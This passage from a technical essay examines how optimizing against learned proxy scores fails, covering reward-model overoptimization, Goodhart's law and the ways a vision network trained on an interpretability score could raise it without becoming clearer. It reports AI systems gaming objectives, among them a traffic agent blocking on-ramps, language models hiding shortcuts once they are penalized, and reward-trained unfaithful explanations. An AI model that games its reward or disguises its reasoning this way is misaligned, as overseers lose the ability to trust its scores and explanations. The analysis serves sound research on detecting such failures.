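| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| *GARDO* method | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The ordinary penalty preserved quality and variety but lost much of the gain in GenEval. The new method applies the penalty only to about 10% of pictures, those that the reward ranks much higher than two other models do. It also resets the reference generator from time to time and increases the reward for good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. It reached the full GenEval score, although HPSv3 ended slightly below its starting value. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the method depends on having suitable additional models.

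When the reward is a preference model, the penalty can lower the score much less. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports a PickScore of 23.31 with the penalty and 23.41 without it, for a generator that starts at about 22.4. Without the penalty, individual pictures were not visibly worse, but their variety collapsed. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a moderate penalty reduced early exploitation of PickScore and HPSv2 without lowering any final score. In *iADD* (2026), the penalty also made training more robust, but the penalized version did not match the researchers' own method without a penalty.

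Making the penalty stronger helps only up to a point. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, found that generators trained with β = 2 could reach a GenEval score of 0.96, while those with β = 3 stopped at 0.95 and those with β = 4 at 0.94. They think part of the problem is that the usual penalty compares the steps by which the two generators turn noise into a picture, not the finished pictures. They kept a moderate penalty of that kind and added a reward based on the pictures themselves:

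extra reward = average distance from the generator's other pictures − average distance from the original generator's pictures.

The first term discourages repetition and the second discourages drift. At a GenEval score of 0.96, together they raised variety by 13%, from 0.174 to 0.196. A version that rewarded variety as measured by DreamSim, the similarity function inside the MIS, raised it by 29%, to 0.225. The larger gain is less convincing because the test also used DreamSim, though a different part of it. Neither version came close to the untrained generator's variety of 0.302. The extra rewards added only 3% to 9% to the time for each training step.

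A drift penalty has another drawback for a network trained on the MIS. Mixed units have to change their activations to become clearer, and a penalty that keeps activations near their original values would hinder that change.

### Visible signs of trouble

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that late in training, scores typically rise while the pictures develop artifacts, oversaturated colors and an increasingly uniform style. Developers can check for this with measures not used in training, but these have to differ enough from the reward. When Wang and colleagues trained on HPSv2, three other measures (PickScore, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score) all rose slightly. A developer who checked only those three would have concluded that the pictures were improving, but tests of whether the pictures followed their prompts revealed the problem.

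Newer preference models still have this problem. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a picture optimized for HPSv3 that scores highly despite violating details of its prompt. The paper finds that standard preference models tend to overvalue bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centered on people, and proposes scoring pictures against written criteria instead.

Loss of variety is harder to notice because preference models score one picture at a time. Passaro and colleagues point out that a generator that makes nearly the same picture every time can still score well on PickScore and ImageReward. The MIS also scores one unit at a time, so a network full of near-duplicate units could have an excellent average score.

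Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the best human evidence of this loss in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, with two reinforcement learning methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which raised the average score from 0.310 to 0.361 and 0.367. But the trained generators produced almost identical faces for different descriptions, and kept the same look when the prompt asked for dark lighting or black and white. Twenty people compared sets of pictures from five generators and chose the set that best showed the requested variety. For lighting and color, they chose the original FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time, the DanceGRPO version 10.3% and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7%.

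Chen and colleagues tried to correct the preference model's bias toward glossy pictures. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy picture's score, so they learned a general adjustment to the model's representation of prompts, meant to have a similar effect. The generator trained on the adjusted score reached only 0.343 on HPSv2.1. But people chose it most often for variety in lighting and color, at 33.7%, and in a separate comparison of all five generators they picked its pictures as best overall 48.2% of the time. Some of this advantage may come from stopping early, since this generator trained for 20 steps and the two reinforcement learning runs lasted 300, although the methods differ too much to compare steps directly.

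## Why an accurate predictor can be a poor target

Some of the metrics and preference models in the image experiments agreed well with people on ordinary pictures but were still bad training objectives. This can happen for several reasons, and more human data would fix some of them without helping the others.

### Defining overoptimization

Overoptimization is optimization carried so far that the score keeps rising while what it stands for stalls or falls. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a formal definition of the worst case, which they call reward hacking. It has two conditions:

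- Before optimization, the score has a positive correlation with the true goal, measured over the cases that the starting system produces.
- After optimization, the system does worse on the true goal than it did at the start.

The first condition excludes scores that were poor measures of the goal from the start. For example, training a system on the opposite of the goal gives a bad result, but no one was misled by a promising correlation.

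Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five settings. In one, a program controlled some of the cars in a traffic simulator. The goal was short commutes, but the program was trained to increase average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The program made its cars block the highway's on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind the blockage were stuck. In another setting, a language model was trained to score well on a small reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer. Its score on a larger reward model, which stood in for the true goal, fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

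For the invented team, the starting system is the network before it trains on the MIS. If people correctly answer 85% of questions about its units, a fall to 80% would meet the definition. A rise to 90% followed by a fall to 87% would not, even though the last part of the training did harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hacking threshold that also covers this case. It is the point where the true value starts to fall while the score continues to rise. In this example, people's accuracy is 90% at that point.

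### Selecting for errors

Suppose a team uses a predictor to score 1,000 units and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that predicted and human scores both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.8, as the MIS and the HIS do. The highest of the 1,000 predicted scores is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. That unit's expected human score is only 0.8 times as far above the mean human score, or about 2.6 standard deviations.

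The gap arises because the top-scoring candidate is usually both good and overrated by the predictor. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to an auction in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. A larger search widens the gap but still finds candidates that do better on the human measure. With a million candidates, the top-scoring one would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean on the predictor and 3.9 on the human measure.

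Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If a score equals the human value plus independent, normally distributed noise that averages zero, then

expected human value = average + (score − average) × Var(human value) / (Var(human value) + Var(noise)).

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score means a higher expected human value. Noise of this kind makes the expected gain smaller than predicted but cannot turn it into a loss.

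Stricter selection makes the score less useful for comparing the best candidates with one another. In the example, the correlation between predicted and human scores is 0.8 over all candidates but only about 0.38 within the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that with normal distributions this correlation shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, while the expected human value keeps rising (provided that the human value varies more than the error).

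For the MIS, the disappointment should be smaller than the example suggests. The MIS has a correlation of about 0.80 with the human scores, and noise in those scores limits even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. Its correlation with people's long-run accuracy is therefore about 0.80 / 0.82, or 0.98. This fits the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people did about as well as predicted on the highest-scoring units.

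Rare, large errors are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the score is wrong by a very large amount. Suppose one unit in 10,000 gets a mistaken bonus of ten standard deviations, unrelated to how interpretable it is. The overall correlation stays at 0.80, and a sample of 767 units, the size of IMI, would probably contain no such unit. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has about a 10% chance of having this bonus, and its expected human score is still about 2.3 standard deviations above average. Searching 100,000 candidates instead would roughly halve that benefit. About ten would have the bonus, and one of them would almost certainly score highest, with an expected human score only about 1.2 standard deviations above average.

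The selected candidate in this example is still better than average. The result can be worse if the largest errors occur on the worst candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a case in which the true value falls to its minimum as the score rises.

Correlation by itself therefore promises little. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where r is the correlation before optimization, the gains are in standard deviations, and χ² measures how much the optimized system's cases differ from the original ones. For the best of n candidates, χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With r = 0.8 and normally distributed scores, the formula guarantees an average gain of at least 0.37 for the best of 10. Beyond about 20 candidates it guarantees nothing, and any confidence has to come from knowing something about the errors.

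### What the score leaves out

A predictor can ignore something that people care about and still be accurate, provided that the missing quantity hardly varied in the data. Suppose people like sharp photographs and dislike grainy ones:

human rating = sharpness − graininess

predicted rating = sharpness.

In the photographs that researchers used to check the predictor, sharpness has a standard deviation of 1 and graininess has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the two are independent, the correlation between predicted and human ratings is 0.995. But a filter that raises sharpness by 1 and graininess by 1.5 would raise the predicted rating by 1 and lower the human rating by 0.5.

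The predictor was no better before the filter than after it. If graininess had varied as much as sharpness in the original photographs, the correlation would have been 0.71, and the researchers would have noticed that the predictor was missing something. Validation data can reveal that a predictor omits a quantity only if that quantity varies in the data. Optimizing against the predictor can then change the omitted quantity by a large amount, as happened with the image metrics that discard information.

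The MIS does not measure a unit's behaviour in the middle of its ranking. The human quiz does not measure it either, so more quiz answers would not reveal the problem.

A related problem arises when a score rewards something that merely accompanies quality. Long answers may tend to be better because well-informed people write more, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Bhalla and colleagues attribute flattering and overly stylized answers from language models to this kind of learning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a working product in which a language model judged another system's explanations. An automatic revision to that system's prompt introduced the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

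### Beyond the data

A predictor can also take the right quantity into account and get its effect wrong outside the range of its data. Gao and colleagues mention answer length as an example. Suppose people's rating of an answer is

rating = 4L − L²,

where L is the length in hundreds of words. The rating is highest at 200 words. If the data contain only answers of 50 to 150 words, longer ones are always better, and a straight line fits the ratings with a correlation of 0.99. The line has no peak, so optimization keeps lengthening the answers. At 400 words it predicts a rating of about 8.9, and people give 0, less than the 3 they gave a typical answer in the data.

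New human ratings of long answers would correct this predictor. New ratings of grainy photographs would reveal the sharpness predictor's error, but fixing it would require adding graininess to the formula. The same distinction applies to the MIS. Developers could retune DreamSim on image pairs it scores incorrectly, but no retuning would make the MIS depend on the middle of a unit's ranking.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) searches for behaviour that does well even under the worst true goal consistent with the measured correlation. It makes explicit that the correlation does not restrict the true goal in cases the starting system never produces. The blocked on-ramps were close to such a case, since human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely.

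However, distance from the starting point is only a rough warning sign. Wahi points out that a system can move far in a direction where the score remains accurate, and that a small change can do harm by making an existing error more common. Some errors are harmless at any distance. For example, a predictor that rates everything 0.1 too high still ranks every candidate correctly.

### What gradients add

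Choosing the best of many candidates can exploit an error in the predictor only if one of the candidates triggers it. But Wahi notes that training can make a behaviour common even if it was once too unlikely to appear in any practical sample. Using a gradient makes this happen much faster.

Suppose a predictor's error is the sum of 10,000 small contributions, each equally likely to be +1 or −1 in an ordinary network. They mostly cancel out, so the sum has a standard deviation of 100. Picking the network with the largest error out of 1,000 would give a sum of only about 320. But a gradient shows which way to push each contribution, so training could bring all of them to +1, for a sum of 10,000, or 100 standard deviations. An ordinary network would have a 1 in 2^10,000 chance of reaching that sum.

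In a real network, the contributions would not move so freely, because the same weights also have to classify images. But a flaw made of many tiny parts could still dominate a gradient, even though it would hardly have affected which 42 units ranked highest by MIS.

### The reward-model experiments

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of overoptimization, using language models. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the large one's score, called the gold score.

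They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

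reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d),

where α sets the initial gain and β the later loss. For instance, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n gain would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, and would be gone at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than guessing. Since simple noise cannot make the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward models' training data. Reinforcement learning, the more powerful method, moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, yet reached a higher peak gold score. Neither method used the gradient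 of the score, so the experiments do not test the danger of following it.

Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same problem when the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of written criteria, instead of a learned score. On a separate set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score's counterpart on those questions climbed to 72%.

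Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under best-of-n and similar methods, the true value can rise and then fall as optimization increases, but it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Under their assumptions it changes direction at most once, so a team that tested people at several levels of optimization could find the best level without testing every one. The proof covers selection among a model's outputs, though, and the true value might change direction more often when a network is trained on the MIS.

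The 2022 experiments left it unclear how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Allowing much more divergence than log M therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward models, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M. The logarithm without the square root did nearly as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

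If the law holds, collecting more data is a weak defence. DreamSim was tuned on about 20,000 comparisons. If every comparison is relevant to every case, raising this to two million would increase the theoretical maximum gain by only about 20%. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human judges or with models trained on the reward, and DreamSim's comparisons concern image similarity rather than interpretability.

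### Choosing photographs instead of changing pixels

In all of these examples, the optimizer can change the thing that the predictor scores. A program that optimizes a 224-by-224-pixel color image, a common input size for classifiers, can adjust about 150,000 numbers, so many tiny errors in a metric can add up. By contrast, when training on the MIS uses photographs as explanations, the optimizer can only select from existing pictures.

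Training cannot add ripples or white dots to a unit's explanation images, which rules out some of the failures seen with image metrics. It also cannot change the similarity DreamSim assigns to any pair of photographs. ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs form about 800 billion pairs. The worst errors that training could exploit already exist among these pairs, so a team could look for them in advance.

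The score can still be gamed, because there are more than 10^840 ways to choose 200 photographs from 1.28 million. Some of these sets will have high DreamSim similarities even though people see nothing in common in the photographs, and training on the score would favor them. Using natural photographs also doesn't make up for what the MIS fails to measure.

Synthesized explanation images would give training much more freedom than photographs would. A feature visualization program builds its picture from the network's responses, so a change in the weights can change any pixel. Training could then exploit flaws in DreamSim that no photograph in the dataset triggers, and small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make DreamSim's similarities collapse. This freedom would still be limited, because the program's constraints keep its pictures smooth and DreamSim would compare them with query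 images that are photographs, which they would have to resemble by its measure. A team that trains on the MIS would be safer computing it from photographs.

Even with photographs, training can change one unit's responses to some images without changing the network's answers, because those answers depend on many units and the others can compensate. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, showed that fine-tuning can replace the photographs that most activate a whole layer's units while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The MIS uses only 400 photographs per unit, about 0.03% of the dataset. Even if a change to one unit made the network misclassify all 400, its accuracy on the training photographs would fall by only 0.03 percentage points, so the task loss would do little to prevent the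 change.

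## Ways a network could raise its score without becoming easier to understand

The image experiments and the MIS formula suggest five ways the invented team's network could raise its score from 0.85 to 0.97 without becoming easier to understand. All five are predictions, because nobody appears to have published a network trained on the MIS. For some, researchers have already found the main ingredient in ordinary networks or built it by hand, while others follow only from the formula.

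### Simple features replace useful ones

A unit that responds to blue can easily get a high score. The photographs that activate it most strongly show seas and skies, and they look nothing like the ones that activate it least, which contain no blue. A high score is harder to reach for a unit that responds to dog snouts, because snouts vary in color and angle. Training on the score could therefore turn snout units into color units.

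In ordinary networks, simple units can score well. The average MIS of a ResNet-50 peaked after one epoch, when its units probably responded to colors and basic shapes. In their survey of 835 networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also found that scores start high in the earliest layers they examined, fall over the first fifth of the network, and then climb for most of the remaining depth. The high early scores are consistent with simple units scoring well, since early layers mostly detect edges, colors and textures. The later climb shows that complex features can score well too.

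The claim that a loss term would bring the simple features back is an inference. The closest parallel is the image generator Janus-Pro, which produced plain scenes with one central object when its reward came from an object detector.

People would do well on the quiz for such units because a blue detector really is easy to understand. But the network might lose accuracy, which the team would notice. To stay accurate, it would have to recognize snouts by combining many simple units, and the hard part would then be understanding the connections between them. A person could understand each of fifty color and edge detectors and still not know how the network combines them to recognize a snout.

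To check for this, the team could measure how well average color, brightness and the amount of fine texture predict each unit's activation. If these explained 20% of the variation for a typical unit before training and 60% afterwards, the units would have become simpler. The team could also run grayscale copies of the photographs through the network, since a unit that depends on color would rank them differently from the originals.

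### Clear extremes and an unclear middle

Suppose a unit responds only to cellphones and rulers, and equally to both. The dataset has 1,300 photographs of each, with activations spread evenly from 0 to 10, so about half of the unit's top 200 photographs show phones and half show rulers. If training weakened the response to rulers by only 16%, the strongest ruler activation would be 8.4. About 208 phone photographs exceed that, so phones would fill the top 200, which would then look like the top photographs of a unit that responds only to phones. Yet the unit would still respond strongly to rulers, which would make up almost half of its top 1,280 photographs.

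People already have trouble with less extreme activations in ordinary networks. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the quiz for ResNet-50 and a CLIP-trained version of it, using the same explanation images but taking the query images from less extreme parts of the ranking. With photographs as explanations, people were right about 80% of the time on the easy version. Accuracy dropped steeply when the strong query came from the 99th percentile, even though such a photograph activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset does, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthesized explanation images, accuracy was already close to the 50% chance level at the 99th percentile.

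The harder quiz would be unfair if a unit's strongest activations reflected a separate kind of behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues found that in each of 15 GoogLeNet units, the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly toward the strongest activations.

This does not rule out a problem with rare features. A perfect ruler detector would respond to about 1,300 photographs, but 12,800 lie above the 99th percentile, so the strong query would not show a ruler. People would have to guess even though the unit is perfectly clear. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from units like this.

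The middle of the ranking matters because it accounts for most of what a unit does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each photograph. They then added up the changes, starting with the photographs that activated the channel most.

| Photographs with the highest activation | Share of the channel's total effect |
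|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top half | 77% |

A strongly activating photograph counts for more than an average one, but these photographs are so few that together they account for very little. The MIS uses 200 of them, which is 0.016% of the ImageNet training set.

Oikarinen and Weng also found a naturally occurring neuron in ResNet-50 that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations to dog-like animals. Someone who saw only the photographs that activate it most would call it a skiing detector.

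Researchers have shown that the extremes can mislead in networks trained without the score. We can infer that training on the score would probably make this more common, because a 16% change is small and the score does not reward going further. The image metrics that discard information failed in a similar way.

The clearest sign that a network has raised its score without becoming easier to understand would be a gain that disappears just below the activation extremes. The team can check for this by computing the MIS with queries from several activation levels, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with the 2nd and 98th percentiles in their survey. If the units are clearer, the scores should rise at every level where their features still appear. Some queries should come from close to the top, because a unit that has become more selective will respond to fewer photographs.

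Another check is to describe each unit with a formula that covers its whole range of activations. Oikarinen and Weng fit a weighted sum of concepts to each unit's activations, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + .... They then test how well a separate model predicts the unit's activations on new photographs from the formula. A unit that had become easier to understand should need fewer concepts for equally good predictions.

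### Work moves to places the score does not cover

The MIS covers only part of a network. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first and last layers, and in vision transformers they scored only certain linear layers. For a convolutional channel, the score uses the average activation over all positions in the image, but the next layer receives the value at each position.

If the team trains on the same selection, the loss term doesn't penalize hard-to-read computation in the rest of the network. That computation could then move to an unscored layer. It could also remain in the scored layers, in the positions where a channel responds or in combinations of small activations that barely affect any unit's ranking.

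Units that never respond are also left out of the average. Suppose 80% of a network's units average 0.92 and the other 20% average 0.57, for an overall average of 0.85. Silencing the lower-scoring group would raise the average to 0.92 without improving any unit. Gradient-based training would not be led directly to this change, because the average jumps only when a unit drops out. A search that keeps whichever network has the higher average could find it more easily.

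The best evidence that a network can move computation to where it isn't measured comes from language models. When Google accidentally penalized openly discussed shortcuts, the model took more of them without mentioning them. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) reports a more general experiment, which compares adding an interpretability constraint to the loss with building it into the network. One constraint requires predictions to depend on the network's internal state only through a set of concepts. Training with the loss term enforced this locally but did not guarantee it for the whole network. It is still an inference that vision networks trained on the MIS would move computation in this way.

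If a network raised its score by moving unclear computation to parts that weren't scored, the score would rise where the team trained on it and fall elsewhere. The team could check for this by scoring the omitted layers and the directions of a new sparse autoencoder. Zimmermann and colleagues scored such directions for one ResNet-50 layer. The layer's units averaged 0.854, while the directions of an autoencoder with ten times as many units averaged up to 0.922. If training raised the average for the units but lowered it for the directions, the layer would probably contain as much unclear computation as before.

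### Units for show

The MIS depends on which photographs activate a unit and ignores what the network does with the result. Suppose the next layer computes

input to the next layer = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ,

where aₖ is the activation of unit k and vₖ is the weight the next layer gives it. If vₖ is zero, unit k has no effect through this layer, but its ranking of the photographs and its MIS stay the same. Dividing all of a unit's activations by a thousand would not change its score either.

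A network could raise its score by having many units that neatly detect blue or stripes, while a smaller group of units that respond to a mix of features performs the task. The task loss would do little to prevent this. The units that contribute least to the task would be the easiest to make clear, because changing them barely reduces accuracy.

Tuning the video encoder libaom for VMAF similarly paid off mostly through altering the picture, not through better compression.

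*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested model-written descriptions of individual neurons in a language model. The descriptions were poor at predicting which inputs would activate a neuron, and the study found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal effects the descriptions implied. One possible reason is that the language model spreads features over many neurons. These neurons were not trained to look clear, so the study shows only that a plausible description is weak evidence of a neuron's role.

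Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence, from vision, that a unit's appearance can differ from its function. In *Don't trust your eyes*, they altered a network so that its feature visualizations no longer matched its behaviour. The added parts distinguish photographs from synthesized pictures, and each altered unit responds differently to the two. The unit behaves normally on photographs, but its visualization can show something unrelated, even the Mona Lisa. They changed the visualizations for the entire last layer of Inception V1, and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

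A second construction gives 512 units of a ResNet-50 layer nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy. It uses units that are inactive on every training photograph and respond only to the much stronger signals that visualization produces. The MIS excludes inactive units, so it would leave these out even though they can still affect how the network processes unusual images.

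Geirhos and colleagues built both versions by hand as a proof of concept, so no network learned them from a score. Neither version would change an MIS computed from photographs, since the altered units respond to photographs as before. However, their tests of unaltered networks also suggest caution, because feature visualizations activated largely different units than photographs of the same class did.

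If the invented network had units for show, switching off its highest-scoring units would change its answers less than it did before training.

### Explanations that hide how an answer was reached

A language model's explanation of its own answer can also have little to do with how it computed that answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied whether reward models encourage such explanations. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B two kinds of task. In one, it solved math problems after being told not to use the solution included in the prompt. In the other, it chose "his" or "her" for a person described by profession, after being told not to rely on stereotypes. In both, the reward model could read the explanation but not see how Llama had reached its answer.

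When a reward model selected the best of 16 responses in a pronoun task, stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while explanations that mentioned relying on the stereotype rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

The math result is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and the share of responses that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But accuracy also rose when the solution was missing, so a large part of the gain didn't come from using it.

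The researchers then trained the language model on the reward model's preferences. To find misleading explanations, they reran each prompt without the cue, which was either the solution or the profession. They called an explanation unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present and the explanation did not mention using it.

Their remedy used the same comparison. If the cue had produced the answer, they added a sentence to the response that said so, and then scored it with the reward model. The table shows how often explanations were unfaithful with the larger of two reward models.

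| Training | Math task | Pronoun task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Reward model with the added admission | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The remedy worked better for pronouns than for math. When Ferreira and colleagues instead took the majority of 16 sampled answers, the unfaithful share fell from 25.0% to 11.7% in the pronoun task but only from 33.9% to 32.5% in the math task. The harm also depended on the reward model. With the smaller model, ordinary training left the unfaithful share in the pronoun task almost unchanged at 13.2%, and the remedy lowered it to 7.4%.

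The study covers only two controlled tasks, each with a known cue that the researchers could remove. In other settings, the right cue can be hard to find. Still, the study shows that training on a score based only on the explanation can make explanations less honest, and that information about the computation can partly correct this. For the MIS, the equivalent information would be how much each unit affects the network's answers.

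### Photographs that DreamSim and people judge differently

If training filled the top of a unit's ranking with photographs that DreamSim wrongly rates as similar to each other, the unit would get a high score even though the photographs looked unrelated to people. This is an inference from the failures of other learned metrics, such as the preference model HPS, which could not reliably tell clean pictures from flawed ones.

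DreamSim's training data may also emphasize the wrong kind of similarity. Colin and colleagues compared six networks' judgments of image similarity with people's. On NIGHTS, the dataset of triplets Fu and colleagues used to tune DreamSim, networks that agreed more with people did not have more interpretable features. The rank correlation between this agreement and results on the clicking task was −0.41, far from significant. The correlation was 0.84 for THINGS, a dataset about broader categories in which people judge, for instance, whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass.

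The comparison covers only six networks, and it concerns the networks being studied, not a similarity function used to score them. Still, it suggests that a score based on visual resemblance could favor units whose photographs look alike over units whose photographs belong together.

DreamSim's judgments can also match people's without either identifying what drives the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues note that the top photographs for a feather detector would mostly show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or the greenery in the background. A participant who thinks the unit detects birds will still pass the quiz.

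In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), participants saw images that strongly activate a unit, then chose which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, would activate it more. They were right only 66% to 67% of the time, and results were similar whether the strongly activating images were synthesized or real photographs. Ordinary networks already have this weakness, and training on the MIS would not correct it.

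If the higher score came from DreamSim's errors, people would do worse on the quiz than the score predicts. The team could find this out earlier by computing the score with DISTS instead, which also predicts people's quiz results fairly well. To detect units that people misunderstand the way they might misunderstand the feather detector, the team would need the covered photographs.

### When the pressure could produce real gains

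Training raises the score in whichever way least harms performance on the task, and sometimes this makes units clearer. In the phone and ruler example, as long as there are rulers among the top 200 photographs, training weakens the unit's response to them. The network probably recognizes those rulers with much the same weights as the other rulers in the dataset, so the unit's response to all rulers should weaken. If another unit already detects rulers, performance on the task falls only slightly.

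However, training stops pushing down the unit's responses to unrelated images once none of those images are among its top activations. A smooth substitute for the MIS might keep training pushing them down for longer. With τ = 1 in the earlier formula, a ruler at 8.4 still has about a fifth of the weight of a phone at 10, so training continues to push it down. With τ = 0.1, it has about one ten-millionth of the weight. A larger τ makes the substitute a less accurate copy of the MIS but possibly a better training objective, because it covers more of the unit's behaviour.

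Real gains in interpretability are also more likely if the network has wider layers. In the survey of 835 networks, wider convolutional and linear layers had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.94. This figure probably overstates the relationship, because Zimmermann and colleagues calculated it from the averages of only five groups of layers. But the trend fits the idea that a network mixes features when it has too few units to give each one its own.

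Colin and colleagues found another encouraging example in DINOv3, a vision model whose training objective explicitly promotes local features. People scored 79.6 out of 100 on the clicking task for DINOv3, compared with 71 for its predecessor, DINOv2, and 86 for an ordinary supervised network of similar size. Across the six networks, those whose features respond to small, concentrated regions tended to be easier to interpret (rank correlation of 0.91 for clicking).

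Some of this may come from the tests themselves, since a concentrated response is easier to click on. But people's written descriptions also agreed more for networks with more concentrated responses (correlation 0.82). In the earlier IMI data, concentration was not reliably linked to quiz results for single units.

DINOv3's training objective did not include a predictor of human judgments, so the model could not learn to exploit such a predictor's errors. The example therefore supports training for a property that helps people, but it does not show whether training on predictions of their judgments would work as well.

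A network's design can also prevent some ways of raising the score without making the network easier to understand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a training recipe that combines interpretability losses with an architecture in which predictions pass through labelled concepts. Engineers can then directly calculate how much each concept contributes to an answer, so they could identify concepts that have little or no effect. Unlike the MIS, the recipe requires concept labels for the training data.

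The hardest cases are features that are useful but unfamiliar. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may do well partly because they have developed "superhuman" features that people cannot readily recognize. Making such a feature recognizable could remove what makes it useful, so it would be easier to raise its score by making the photographs that activate it most strongly look more alike. Interpretability is most likely to improve for units that mix a few familiar things, in layers with enough capacity to represent those things separately.

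### Readings for the invented case

The table shows what each explanation of the rise to 0.97 predicts for four further readings, compared with the same readings before training.

| Explanation | Score with less extreme queries | Score in parts not trained on | Effect of switching off high-scoring units | Human accuracy on the original quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units became clearer | Rises | Steady or higher | About the same | Near 97% |
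| Simple features replaced useful ones | Rises | May fall | May shrink | Near 97% |
| Only the extremes became clearer | Barely changes | Steady | About the same | Near 97% |
| Work moved elsewhere | May rise | Falls | Shrinks | Near 97% |
| Units for show | Rises | Steady | Shrinks sharply | Near 97% |
| DreamSim's errors | May rise | Steady | About the same | Well below 97% |

Repeating the original quiz with new participants would reveal only DreamSim's errors. In the other four cases, people would answer about as well as the score predicts, so a team could wrongly conclude that training had made the network easier to understand.

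Suppose people's accuracy rises from 85% to 96%, but the score with queries from just below the extremes rises only from 0.66 to 0.67, and switching off the high-scoring units has the same effect as before. Then training most likely improved the top and bottom of each ranking and little else. If the score with those queries had risen from 0.66 to 0.80, real gains would be more plausible, but the team would still have to check whether the units now respond mainly to color or texture. Different units may have changed in different ways, so the team should measure individual units as well as the average.

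The size of the increase also helps narrow the possible explanations. In ordinary networks, only about one unit in twenty scores above roughly 0.95, so silencing units could bring the average to 0.97 only by removing most of the network, which would almost certainly have lowered its accuracy. Units for show could raise the average that far only if there were many of them. If they scored 0.99 and the other units stayed at 0.85, they would have to make up about 86% of the network.

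Cleaning up the extremes has no such limit, because a network can do this in every unit at once with little effect on accuracy. The team should suspect this explanation first unless the readings show otherwise.

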